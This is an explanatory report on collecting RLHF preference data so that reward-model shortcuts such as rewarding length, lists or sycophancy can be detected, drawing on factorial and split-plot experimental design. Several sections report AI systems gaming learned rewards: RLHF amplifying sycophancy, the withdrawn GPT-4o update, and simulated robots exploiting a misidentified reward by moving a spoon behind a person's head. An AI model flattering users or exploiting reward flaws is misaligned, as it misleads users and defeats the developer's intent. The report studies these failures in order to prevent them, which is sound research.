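# Designing preference data collection so that shortcuts become detectable

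## How can preference data teach a model to reward the wrong thing?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further on human judgements, so that they answer questions helpfully instead of just continuing a document. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For most requests, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually look at two answers and tell which is better. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert counts this among the core reasons the procedure works.

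### From choices to scores

A comparison consists of a prompt (a question or an instruction), two responses to it, and a choice between them. The responses usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one. The person who chooses, the annotator, may be a paid contractor or a user of the finished product, and some developers use another language model instead. Interfaces differ in how much detail they collect. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-step scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint, so annotators could not declare a tie. A five-step scale has a midpoint that can represent one. For training, Anthropic's researchers still reduced each rating to a winner and a loser.

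Each training example contains only a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, without the reasons for the choice. As Lambert points out, the preferred response is only the best of the responses shown, and all of them may be wrong.

A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model itself, with its output changed to a single number r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. Developers fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

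P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ converts a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives about 90%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), this means minimising a loss, the sum of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all comparisons. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the winner scores far higher, and a great deal when the loser does. Adding five points to every response to the same prompt changes nothing, because the loss depends only on score differences within a prompt. The language model is then trained against the finished reward model, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of response that score well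 more frequent.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, making each winner more probable relative to its loser. The formula stays the same, but a response's score is now a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, *Selective Tie Learning*, 2026).

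Neither procedure uses the annotator's reasons for choosing a response, so the model can lower its loss by using any property that helps distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, whether or not the developer cares about that property.

### What counts as spurious

From here on, quality means the properties of a response that the developer wants to reward. A spurious feature is a property that accompanies the preferred responses in the data but that the developer does not want to reward for its own sake. Common examples are length, bulleted lists, technical jargon, and sycophancy, which is agreement with whatever the user seems to believe. A shortcut is a trained model's reliance on a spurious feature. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reward models, takes this idea from earlier work on machine learning in general, where a shortcut is reliance on a correlation that predicts well on the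 training data but does not match the task the developer intended.

These definitions leave the developer to decide what counts as padding, which can be harder than it looks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested several features, including verbosity, for which models favoured the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. The paper illustrates verbosity with two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. One is a plain sentence about the heart, the muscles and stress. The other, given as the wordy example, makes the same three points at greater length. But it also mentions jogging and cycling, and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, which someone planning to take up exercise might well want to know. Whether these details are padding depends on what the developer wants the model to do for that user.

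Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same point about tasks: a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so no single rule about length fits both. Many different reward functions can explain the same set of choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a spurious feature and one that really belongs to quality can be impossible to tell apart from the comparisons alone. They add that features such as length are partly informative about quality, which is why a blanket penalty on long answers is crude. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) treat a feature as spurious by design, meaning that the developer does not want it to determine how the model behaves later, even though it may well sway annotators.

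To detect shortcuts, a lab therefore has to list at least some of the ones it suspects before it collects any data, perhaps separately for each type of prompt.

### A hundred pairs

Suppose a lab has 100 pairs of responses, and one response in each pair is clearly longer. In 90 of them the longer response is also the better one, perhaps because the model that wrote them tends to write more when it knows the subject. The annotators always pick the better response, so every label is correct.

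Suppose the longer response is labeled better in 90 of 100 pairs. A reward model that measures only length agrees with those 90 labels, and on those pairs it prefers the same response as a model that tracks quality perfectly. Only the other ten pairs, where the shorter response is better, can reveal the difference. Testing on new pairs from the same source would not help much, because the length-only model would again be right about 90% of the time, and a developer could easily mistake it for a good reward model with a little noise.

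The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much a model can gain by relying on length. If the model gives the longer response a fixed bonus of w points and ignores everything else, the best fit makes σ(w) equal to 0.9, which puts w at about 2.2. The average loss per pair drops from 0.69, the value for coin-tossing, to 0.33, so the model eliminates more than half of the loss without considering quality. About 70% of the remaining loss comes from the ten exceptional pairs, so most of the pressure to learn anything better than length comes from a tenth of the data.

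Changing the pairs can remove the benefit of relying on length, even with the same annotators. If the longer response is better in 50 pairs and worse in the other 50, the length-only model is right half the time, and the best value of w, its weight on length, is zero.

Collecting more pairs from the original source would not have helped, because a thousand of them would still contain about 900 of one kind and 100 of the other, and the best bonus for length alone would still be 2.2 points. A model that could judge quality perfectly would have no use for length, but real models judge it imperfectly, and length still helps them predict the preferred response when their estimates of quality are unreliable. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified, linear form of DPO, in which correlations in the training data generally leave some weight on spurious features even when the data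 are unlimited. They also trained a small neural network on synthetic comparisons and tested it on pairs with the correlation reversed. *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, their plain-language account of the work, reports that accuracy on those pairs stayed at around 25% while the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. The result is limited evidence of the size of the problem in a commercial system, because the data were synthetic and the network small, but it does show that more data alone does not solve the problem.

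Annotators also make mistakes. If they pick the worse response one time in ten, at random, in the original 90/10 data, the shorter response wins 18 comparisons. It is actually better in only nine of them, so half of the apparent evidence against the shortcut is annotator error. A team that cleaned its data by discarding labels that disagree with a length-reliant reward model would remove the nine correct labels along with the nine wrong ones.

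### Co-occurrence and annotator bias

In the example with perfect annotators, the shortcut came entirely from which pairs the lab happened to have. This source of shortcuts is co-occurrence, where the better responses have the feature more often and the model learns that pattern from correct labels.

In other cases, annotators are biased toward a feature and choose the response that has it even when that response is no better. Sycophancy is the standard example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues (2024) that responses matching the user's beliefs are more likely to win even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may find the agreeable answer more supportive or less embarrassing for the user, without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception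 themselves. Either way, a reward model that accurately fits their choices scores agreeing with the user above correcting them, and training a language model to maximize that score can make it more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

The two sources can produce the same pattern in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set and found that, when only one of the two responses had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. This could be because the formatted responses were better organised and deserved to win, because people like lists, or because of any mixture of the two.

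The distinction matters because planned variation can remove co-occurrence but can only reveal annotator bias. In the balanced set, the longer response is better in 50 pairs and worse in the other 50. If annotators who favor length pick the longer response in ten of the pairs where it is worse, and judge the rest correctly, the longer response wins 60 comparisons out of 100. Co-occurrence cannot explain the ten extra wins, because the lab removed it by balancing the pairs. Collecting more data this way would not remove the bias, since another thousand balanced pairs judged by the same annotators would produce about 600 wins for length. The lab can also attribute the extra wins to bias only if it knows, from a source other than those annotators, that the split was even.

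Correcting the bias takes better judgements, which can come from people who know the subject, more time per comparison, or a means of checking facts. Moya and colleagues make the same distinction in their plain-language account. Their remedy, which adds pairs of equally good responses to the data, is meant for models that learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, and the collector must find pairs that really are equally good. In the discussion below the post, a reader imagined that judgements from a quick look at a response correlate at 0.8 with its actual quality, and judgements from a careful look at 0.95. According to the reply, a lab with no better check than the careful look cannot use the method to exceed that accuracy, but can use it to reduce the model's reliance on whatever impresses people at a glance. The formal theory is narrower still, because it assumes that changing only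 the spurious features would not change human preferences, which rules out annotator bias.

It is an open question how much improving human judgement can help. Shapira and colleagues think that eliminating human bias at the source is often infeasible, and they propose penalizing agreement during later training instead. Even so, a lab needs to know that the bias exists, and its direction, before it can correct for it at any stage.

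### What a collector can vary

A lab that commissions comparisons controls who judges, what instructions the judges get, which prompts they see, and which responses they compare. According to Lambert, labs already make decisions about all four. They hire a data company or recruit their own annotators, agree on long instructions covering priorities and corner cases, gather prompts, and generate responses. The responses preferably come from a recent version of the model being trained, because each model family has its own writing habits.

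Prompts and responses determine which pairs exist, so a lab can use them to separate features that usually occur together, such as length and quality. It can look for prompts that call for a short answer, or have a model write good short responses and bad long ones. Annotators and instructions affect how those pairs are judged. If one group of annotators picks the longer response far more often than another group does on the same pairs, the difference must come from the annotators, though it does not show which group is right.

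This division holds only as long as the collector keeps the four apart, and common practice often ties them together. Many annotators write their own prompts and then judge the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers because of their profession. If the responses with more jargon win, a lab cannot tell whether the questions called for jargon or the experts just like it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the same arrangement makes sycophancy worse, because a person who writes a mistaken premise into a prompt is most likely to reward a response that accepts it. Assigning each prompt to a random annotator, instead of to the person who wrote it, would separate the influence of the prompt from that of the annotator's taste. It would also make long conversations hard to collect,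 as Lambert observes, because the person talking to the model must choose a response before the conversation can continue.

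## When can a dataset tell quality apart from a feature that accompanies it?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar see the case of medical experts judging answers to their own questions as one of several ways a comparison can fail as an experiment. They borrow from causal inference, the part of statistics used to estimate, for example, what a drug would have done for a patient who did not take it. In their version, the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the annotator's choice. A reward model has to predict what the annotator would have chosen between two other responses, because it will score text that no annotator has seen.

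### The conditions

Consistency requires the recorded choice to be the one the annotator makes when shown that pair. An interface that sometimes swapped the two responses before saving the label would violate consistency. The absence of confounding requires that the pairs a person judges be unrelated to how that person would judge them. The medical experts violate this condition, and randomly assigning prompts to annotators restores it.

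In a drug trial, the remaining condition is that every patient could have received every treatment. Text can't realistically meet this condition, because almost no prompt and pair of responses occurs twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features of the text instead. They assume that some list of features, such as the topic of the prompt and the accuracy and length of the response, contains everything that affects the reward, which they call latent sufficiency. If this holds, a lab does not need to have seen a particular text before, only texts with the same features.

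Overlap then requires every combination of feature values to have some chance of occurring:

0 < P(prompt features = a, first response's features = b, second response's features = c) < 1, for all a, b and c

The paper's examples show how easily a dataset can come close to violating this condition. Complete answers tend to be long, so few are both complete and succinct. Questions about work draw formal answers, so there are few informal ones. When all the conditions hold, the average choice among pairs with given features equals the average choice the lab would get if it deliberately produced pairs with those features.

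The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Data from several environments can sometimes separate features under weaker assumptions, though Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave that case to later work.

A more important limit is that the conditions concern what annotators choose, not what the developer wants. All of them can hold even when every annotator is biased toward length, and a reward model trained on enough data would then correctly learn that annotators favor longer responses.

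### How thin overlap hurts

In practice, rare combinations are a more common problem than missing ones. To study their effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model scored responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They kept the scores for truthfulness and instruction-following and replaced real preferences with a rule, so that annotator bias plays no part. Each response's reward is a quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score. The response with the higher reward wins, and ties are broken at random.

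They drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs. The sets differed in how strongly the difference in truthfulness between a pair's two responses correlated with the difference in instruction-following. The reward model was a small network that took its input from Llama-3-8B, a language model whose weights stayed fixed. It was trained on the texts and the labels but not the scores. Each trained model was then tested on two sets of 15,000 new pairs. One set had the same correlation as the training data. The other had a correlation of −0.8 and contained only opposed pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

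| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on opposed pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Expected share of opposed pairs in training | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |

The bottom row gives the share of opposed pairs, in which each response is better on one of the two qualities. It comes from a formula in the paper's appendix, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which holds when the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. This share explains the pattern, because only opposed pairs reveal how much weight a model gives to each quality. If one response is better on both, the model will rank the pair correctly whatever the weights. At a correlation of 0.9, about one pair in seven is opposed.

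A lab that tested its reward model only on more data from the same source would see accuracy fall by less than two points across the table and would probably not worry. On the opposed pairs, accuracy falls by 6.7 points. At a correlation of 0.9, the model does almost ten points worse on opposed pairs than on same-source data, but that gap overstates the effect of the correlation because opposed pairs are harder. The two qualities partly cancel in the reward, which makes the comparisons closer, and even the model trained without correlation does about five points worse on them. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback, so the column for 0.6 is roughly what a lab would get without planning anything.

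Neither quality in this experiment is spurious, since both count toward the reward. The results show what thin overlap does to a model that has to weigh two features, and applying them to quality and length takes a further step. The step seems reasonable to me only in direction, not in size, because

 the size depends on how easily a model can read each feature, and length is far easier to read than truthfulness.

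At a correlation of 1 the opposed pairs disappear, and any division of credit between the two features fits the data equally well, so the division depends on the training process. A 2026 forum post, *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, tested this case with text classifiers. One classifier was trained only on Spanish code and English prose, then tested on Spanish prose and English code. It had learned to distinguish the languages rather than code from prose. Across 1,326 such comparisons among 37 features, a single "strength" number for each feature predicted which one a fine-tuned model would follow in 92.4% of held-out pairings. Sycophancy, lying and harmfulness were among the weakest features. The post describes its rigor as modest and gives about an 80% chance that its overall story is right. If that story is right, a dataset in which honest answers always come in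 one style would probably teach a model the style.

### Where a spurious weight comes from

The UltraFeedback experiment shows that reliance grows as overlap shrinks, but not how much weight a feature ends up with. Moya and colleagues derive that for a simplified form of DPO, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let θ be the change in the weights from the reference model. Training minimises the average of

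−log σ(β θ·Δφ)

where β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The slope of this average loss is

−β E[(1 − σ(β θ·Δφ)) Δφ]

with E standing for the average over all pairs. Each pair pulls the weights toward the winner's features, and pulls harder when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

No exact formula gives the point where the pulls balance. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that score differences are small, which allows them to replace 1 − σ(z) with 1/2 − z/4. The slope becomes

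−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ

Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the table of average products of its entries. Training stops where the slope is zero, which gives the equilibrium equation:

Σθ = (2/β) μ

With one core feature (c), which stands for quality, and one spurious feature (s), say length, this is a pair of ordinary equations:

Σcc θc + Σsc θs = (2/β) μc

Σsc θc + Σss θs = (2/β) μs

The averages μc and μs measure how much better and how much longer the winners are than the losers. Σsc is positive when the better response in a pair tends to be the longer one. Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the sign of μ but leaves Σ unchanged, so Σ depends only on which pairs the lab collected, while μ also depends on what the annotators chose.

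Solving for the weight on length gives

θs = (2/β) × (μs − (Σsc/Σcc) μc) / (Σss − Σsc²/Σcc)

Moya and colleagues split this weight into two parts. Mean spurious bias comes from μs, the tendency of winners to have the feature. Correlation leakage comes from μc by way of Σsc. They prove that if either μs or Σsc is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning nonzero unless the two parts cancel exactly.

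### A worked example

Take β = 2, Σcc = Σss = 1, Σsc = 0.6, μc = 0.5 and μs = 0.4. One dataset with these values consists of pairs in which one response is better and one is longer, with each difference counted as +1 or −1. The better response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. Annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, and the longer response wins 70% of the time. The equations become

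θc + 0.6 θs = 0.5

0.6 θc + θs = 0.4

and the solution is θc ≈ 0.41 and θs ≈ 0.16. Mean spurious bias contributes 0.625 to the weight on length, and leakage takes away 0.469. Typical score differences in this example are around 1, which is about as far as the approximation can be trusted. The exact DPO loss gives 0.45 and 0.19, so the picture holds.

If balancing the pairs brings both Σsc and μs to zero while μc stays at 0.5, the weight on quality becomes 0.5 and the weight on length becomes 0. If annotators reward length for its own sake, μs and the weight on length both stay positive after balancing.

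The annotators in this example are of the latter kind. The percentages above imply that they choose the better response 78% of the time when it is longer, but only 62.5% of the time when it is shorter. Suppose the lab keeps these annotators and balances the pairs, so that the better response is longer in exactly half of them. The better response then wins about 70% of comparisons and the longer one about 58%. With μc = 0.41, μs = 0.16 and Σsc = 0, the equations give weights of 0.41 and 0.16. These are the same weights as before balancing, because the original equations had already attributed to quality everything that quality could explain.

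### Correlation alone need not cause reliance

The formula gives zero weight on length when

μs = (Σsc/Σcc) μc

In the example, this means μs = 0.3, so the longer response wins 65% of the time. Annotators who choose the better response 75% of the time, whatever its length, produce this rate, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The model then puts no weight on length, even though the better response is still the longer one in 80% of pairs.

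Unbiased annotators, which the paper's theory assumes, tend to produce this cancellation. If they follow the Bradley-Terry formula on quality alone, and the model can represent quality, then fitting the exact loss to unlimited data recovers their weights, including the zero on length. This is a standard property of logistic regression, to which DPO reduces here. The proof of the theorem sets the cancellation aside as a coincidence, which it would be if μ and Σ were unrelated, but annotators produce μ by judging the pairs that Σ describes.

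The paper's experiments avoid the problem, as its appendix shows. For the main linear experiment, Moya and colleagues drew labels from a formula that includes the spurious features, so their simulated annotators rewarded those features directly. In this report's terms, that is annotator bias, not co-occurrence. A follow-up experiment compared three ways of making the data. One drew the differences between winners and losers directly, without annotators, and another used uncorrelated features and annotators who rewarded both spurious and non-spurious ones.

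Only the remaining version tests co-occurrence by itself, because its features are correlated but its annotators respond only to quality. Its spurious weights rose early in training, overshot the predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above the prediction after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score differences too large for the approximation. The downward drift would also be expected if the weights were returning to zero. Both explanations fit the early rise, since the first training step follows μ, and μs is positive whenever longer responses win more often. A model whose training stops early could therefore keep a shortcut that longer training on the same data would remove.

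In another experiment in the appendix, the labels depend on quality alone, yet accuracy on pairs with the spurious features reversed levelled off just below chance as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. This result is harder to explain, but a limit on the total size of the weights may be part of the reason. If the limit keeps the quality weights smaller than needed to fit the labels, the model partly compensates by using correlated features, and adding data does not change the limit.

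### When the model cannot read quality well

So far the model has had direct access to quality, which real reward models lack. Suppose the lab in the worked example has unbiased annotators (μs = 0.3), but the model's measure of quality contains random error as large as the quality difference. Σcc then rises from 1 to 2, and the weights become about 0.20 on quality and 0.18 on length, so the model relies on length almost as much as on quality even though every annotator ignores length.

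Balancing works here because the weights become 0.25 and 0 when Σsc and μs are zero. This situation gives the strongest reason to plan which pairs to collect, and it probably describes most real training.

Imperfect reading of quality also explains why Moya and colleagues could not remove a neural network's shortcut by adding more data. The network's inputs were a noisy version of quality and a spurious feature that carried information about the same quality, so using the feature remained the best way to predict the labels no matter how many comparisons were added.

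### Does more data help?

Moya and colleagues split a trained model's error on new data into two parts. The estimation term comes from the limited size of the training set and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the new data and the weights that unlimited training data would produce, so more pairs from the same source don't change it.

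The shift term does harm only if the feature's relation to quality changes. In the original worked example, winners score an average of 0.53 points higher than losers. If longer responses start to lose as often as they used to win, and quality matters as much as before, the gap falls to 0.28 points.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar appear to disagree, but the two papers make different assumptions. They describe the losses in their UltraFeedback experiment as a statistical problem of limited data, and they note that the features would be identifiable with infinite data. If the conditions hold, the labels depend only on features the model can recover, and some opposed pairs exist, then the model will learn the right weights given enough data. Thin overlap only increases the amount needed. In ordinary linear regression, two features with a correlation of 0.9 need about five times as many observations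 as uncorrelated ones for the same precision, and features with a correlation of 0.99 need about 50 times as many. Permanent error requires another cause, such as annotators who reward the feature or a model that cannot detect quality.

The experiment did not test whether the UltraFeedback losses would disappear with more data, because every training set had 15,000 pairs. Some of the reward model's reliance on the correlation may well be permanent, since it had to recover truthfulness and instruction-following from fixed inputs and never reached 70% accuracy on labels that were almost free of noise. A lab can check for this by training on, say, a quarter, a half and all of its data and testing each model on opposed pairs. If accuracy levels off well below that on ordinary pairs of similar difficulty, more data from the same source is unlikely to help.

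### Robots that passed the test

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on someone's arm. Preferences came from a known reward formula, so the researchers could check what the reward models had learned. With 52,326 comparisons per task, the models predicted between 93% and 98% of new preferences correctly. But robots trained on these rewards succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for robots trained on the true formula.

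The feeding robot failed because its data lacked overlap. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the position along the line toward it changed together. The reward model learned to reward position rather than distance, and the robot learned to score higher by moving the spoon past the face and behind the head. Almost no comparisons in the data showed that this was bad.

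This also shows why a developer should not assume the shift term will stay harmless. Training itself changed the data, because the robot searched for whatever scored well and left the situations in which the reward model was accurate. Reinforcement learning on a language model involves the same kind of search, although developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point.

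Another version of the feeding task violated latent sufficiency by hiding the food on the spoon from the reward model. The robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. Noise in the preferences also made behaviour worse while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high, so high accuracy was weak evidence of good behaviour.

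Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to study the same failure. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it walks and settles when it stops. Agents in the data usually stop at the goal, so still water looks like success. With standard training, some runs learned the goal and others learned the spurious feature, and each method's average result depended largely on how many runs learned the spurious feature. This gives labs an easy warning sign to check. If reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points disagree about opposed pairs, the data probably don't determine which feature matters.

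### Other training methods

Moya and colleagues' theory covers a simplified form of DPO, and the robots used separate reward models. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested language models more directly in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and with KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. They set the level of spurious correlation in the training data at 10% or 90% and evaluated 162 trained versions of Llama models in three sizes.

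Accuracy often fell at the higher level, but not always, and it fell little in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the theorem, in which any correlation leads to harm. It fits better with the idea that models rely on a spurious feature when they cannot judge quality by other means, since a model that can check a calculation gains little from a stylistic hint. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, planned variation would help most on prompts where the model judges quality poorly, such as open-ended advice or specialist questions, and a lab with a limited budget could start with those prompts.

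## How would an experimental design vary annotators, instructions, prompts and styles at once?

Suppose a lab hires specialists to judge its difficult prompts and also gives them new instructions that warn against rewarding length. If longer responses then win less often than before, the lab cannot tell whether the specialists or the instructions caused the change. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) shows the same mistake in a chemical experiment with four runs. Both runs at 250 degrees used 1.0% catalyst and both runs at 200 degrees used 1.5%, so a change in yield could come from either the temperature or the catalyst, and repeating the same runs would not separate the two.

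Annotators, instructions, prompts and response styles can become confounded in this way. Statisticians have worked on the problem for a century, mostly in farming and manufacturing, and most of their methods carry over to preference data.

### Randomisation, blocking and crossing

Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, wanted field trials to be more precise and to give a valid estimate of their own error. Experimenters had tended to confuse these two aims, and Fisher's *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) was a first attempt to set out principles for both.

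The lab would randomly assign each annotator's instructions and response pairs, and randomise which response appears first on the screen. If annotators chose their own tasks, people who enjoy long explanations might choose the topics that call for them. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and the lab can calculate how large those are likely to be, which gives it a valid estimate of error.

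Blocking makes comparisons more precise. Fisher compared treatments on neighbouring plots because soil varies across a field. Pairs of responses vary too, and some long answers are much more tempting to annotators than others. If both annotator pools judge the same pairs, the difference between the pools no longer depends on which pool happened to get the more tempting answers.

Crossing the factors deals with confounding. Yates (1937), in *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*, defines a factorial experiment as one that includes all combinations of several factors. Fisher preferred this to changing one factor at a time because every observation in a factorial design helps to estimate every main effect, which is the average effect of one factor over all levels of the others. Suppose a lab crosses two annotator pools with two sets of instructions and collects 200 comparisons in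 each of the four combinations. All 800 comparisons help to compare the pools, 400 against 400, and the same 800 help to compare the instructions. If the lab changed one factor at a time, it would need a baseline group, a group with the new pool and a group with the new instructions. Each group would need 400 comparisons for the same precision, or 1,200 in all.

Those 1,200 comparisons also wouldn't measure interactions, which occur when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A warning against rewarding length might work on crowd workers but have no effect on specialists, who already ignored length. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, adds that a conclusion has a wider basis if it comes from an experiment in which the other factors varied. If a lab tests its warning only on crowd workers judging prompts from contractors, it learns the warning's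 effect for that combination and has to guess its effect for others.

### Sixteen cells

The following design puts these ideas together for one suspected feature, length. Every pair has a longer and a shorter response, and the outcome is whether the longer one wins. Four codes describe each comparison:

| Code | −1 | +1 |
|---|---|---|
| q (quality) | The longer response is worse | The longer response is better |
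| a (pool) | Crowd workers | Subject specialists |
| b (instructions) | Plain | Plain, plus a warning against rewarding length |
| c (prompt source) | Contractors | Users of the product |

The model for the outcome is

logit P = b0 + bQ·q + bA·a + bB·b + bC·c

where P is the probability that the longer response wins and logit P is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)).

The coefficient b0 measures how strongly length influences annotators' choices. Given two equally good responses, annotators choose the longer one half the time if b0 is zero and 53% of the time if b0 is 0.12. It corresponds to the spurious weight θs of the linear model discussed earlier, except that it describes the annotators and not the model trained on their choices. Half the pairs have q = +1 and half have q = −1, so co-occurrence contributes nothing to b0, and a nonzero value points to annotator bias. The coefficients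 bA, bB and bC measure how the influence of length changes across conditions. A negative bA, for example, means that length sways specialists less than crowd workers. The coefficient bQ measures how closely the choices follow quality.

For illustration, let b0 = 0.12, bQ = 1, bA = −0.10, bB = −0.06 and bC = 0.04. The longer response then wins at these rates:

| Pool | Instructions | Prompts | Longer is better | Longer is worse |
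|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Plain | Contractors | 77.6% | 31.9%* |
| Crowd | Plain | Users | 78.9%* | 33.6% |
| Crowd | Warning | Contractors | 75.4%* | 29.3% |
| Crowd | Warning | Users | 76.9% | 31.0%* |
| Specialists | Plain | Contractors | 73.9%* | 27.7% |
| Specialists | Plain | Users | 75.4% | 29.3%* |
| Specialists | Warning | Contractors | 71.5% | 25.4%* |
| Specialists | Warning | Users | 73.1%* | 26.9% |

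(Asterisks mark a subset of cells discussed below.) Each row is a collection condition, and its two percentages add up to 100 when length does not affect annotators' choices. The sum is 100 for specialists who have read the warning and judge responses to users' prompts, 112.5 for crowd workers with plain instructions on the same prompts, and 96.9 for specialists with the warning on contractors' prompts. In this last condition the warning has overcorrected, and annotators slightly favour the shorter response.

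### Quality has to come from somewhere else

As with the balanced set of 100 pairs described earlier, the lab must establish q without relying on the annotators whose bias it wants to measure. If it used their choices to define quality, they would agree with q every time, and the lab couldn't detect their bias.

An independent q is easy to get for some prompts. A mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can be run against tests, and an editor can insert a factual error into a response that had none. For open-ended advice, the lab may have to pay a separate panel with more time and access to references, and that panel may itself favor longer responses.

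Even a small bias in the check can make annotators look biased when they aren't. Suppose annotators ignore length and choose the better response 80% of the time, but the checker wrongly marks the longer response as better in 10% of the pairs where it is worse. With 50 pairs of each kind, it mislabels five. The longer response then wins 74.5% of the pairs where it is labeled better and 20% of the others. Fitting the model gives b0 = −0.16, as if the annotators were biased against length and would choose the longer of two equal responses only 46% of the time. That is four points below 50%, more than the three points the lab may be hoping to detect. Random errors in q do less damage because, in a balanced set, they mostly shrink bQ and leave b0 unchanged.

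### Running half of the cells

A fractional design reduces the work of filling all sixteen cells. The asterisks in the table mark the eight cells in which q = abc, the product of the other three codes. Each level of each factor still occurs in four of them. The average log-odds are 0.02 in the four specialist cells and 0.22 in the four crowd cells, and half the difference is −0.10, the correct value of bA. The other coefficients are also correct, as long as the model has no interactions.

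Once interactions are included, some effects are aliases of each other, meaning their codes agree in every cell the lab has run. Multiplying both sides of q = abc by a gives qa = bc, because a² = 1. Similarly, qb = ac and qc = ab. Each main effect is an alias of a three-factor interaction (a = qbc, for example), and b0 is an alias of the four-factor interaction. NIST, the US standards institute, works through the same structure in its engineering statistics handbook, with factors numbered 1 to 4 and the rule 4 = 123.

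For example, specialists probably judge quality more accurately than crowd workers, so the true model might have an extra term of 0.3·q·a. In the half design, this term can't be distinguished from 0.3·b·c. A lab that attributed it to b and c would conclude that the warning reduces the influence of length on contractors' prompts (an effect of −0.36) and increases it on users' prompts (+0.24). The lab might then rewrite its instructions for one prompt source, even though the term came from the specialists' more accurate judgments of quality.

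NIST describes a way to fix this by adding four cells instead of the other eight. The lab reruns the four cells that had q = −1, this time with q = +1. In the resulting twelve cells, no two-factor interaction has the same code as another, so the lab can estimate the specialists' accuracy separately from the effect of the warning. However, the estimates are now correlated, and each coefficient is only as precise as it would be with eight uncorrelated cells.

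For preference data, the half fraction q = abc saves less than it seems to, because it still requires all eight collection conditions. Each condition also contains only one kind of pair. For example, crowd workers given plain instructions and contractors' prompts would never see a pair in which the longer response is better, so that condition would lack overlap, and attentive annotators might notice the pattern. A half fraction defined by c = ab would need only four conditions and keep both kinds of pair in each, but it would alias the pool effect with the interaction of instructions and prompts.

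Either half would still require the lab to recruit and train four groups, one for each combination of pool and instructions, and each group can easily judge prompts from both sources. With these four factors, a lab should therefore probably run all sixteen cells. Running only a fraction of the cells makes more sense when there are more factors. Eight two-level factors have 256 combinations, and NIST gives a 48-cell plan that estimates all eight main effects and all 28 two-factor interactions.

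### Factors that are costly to change

A fully randomised experiment would choose the annotator pool and the instructions anew for every comparison. This is impractical because annotators take time to train, and someone who has read the warning cannot unread it. Fisher invented split-plot designs for a similar difficulty. *Split-Plot Designs*, by Jones and Nachtsheim, gives the example of a farmer who must irrigate each field in a single way but can put different fertilisers on different parts of it. The fields are whole plots and the parts are subplots. The experimenter first randomises irrigation across the fields, then randomises fertilisers within each field.

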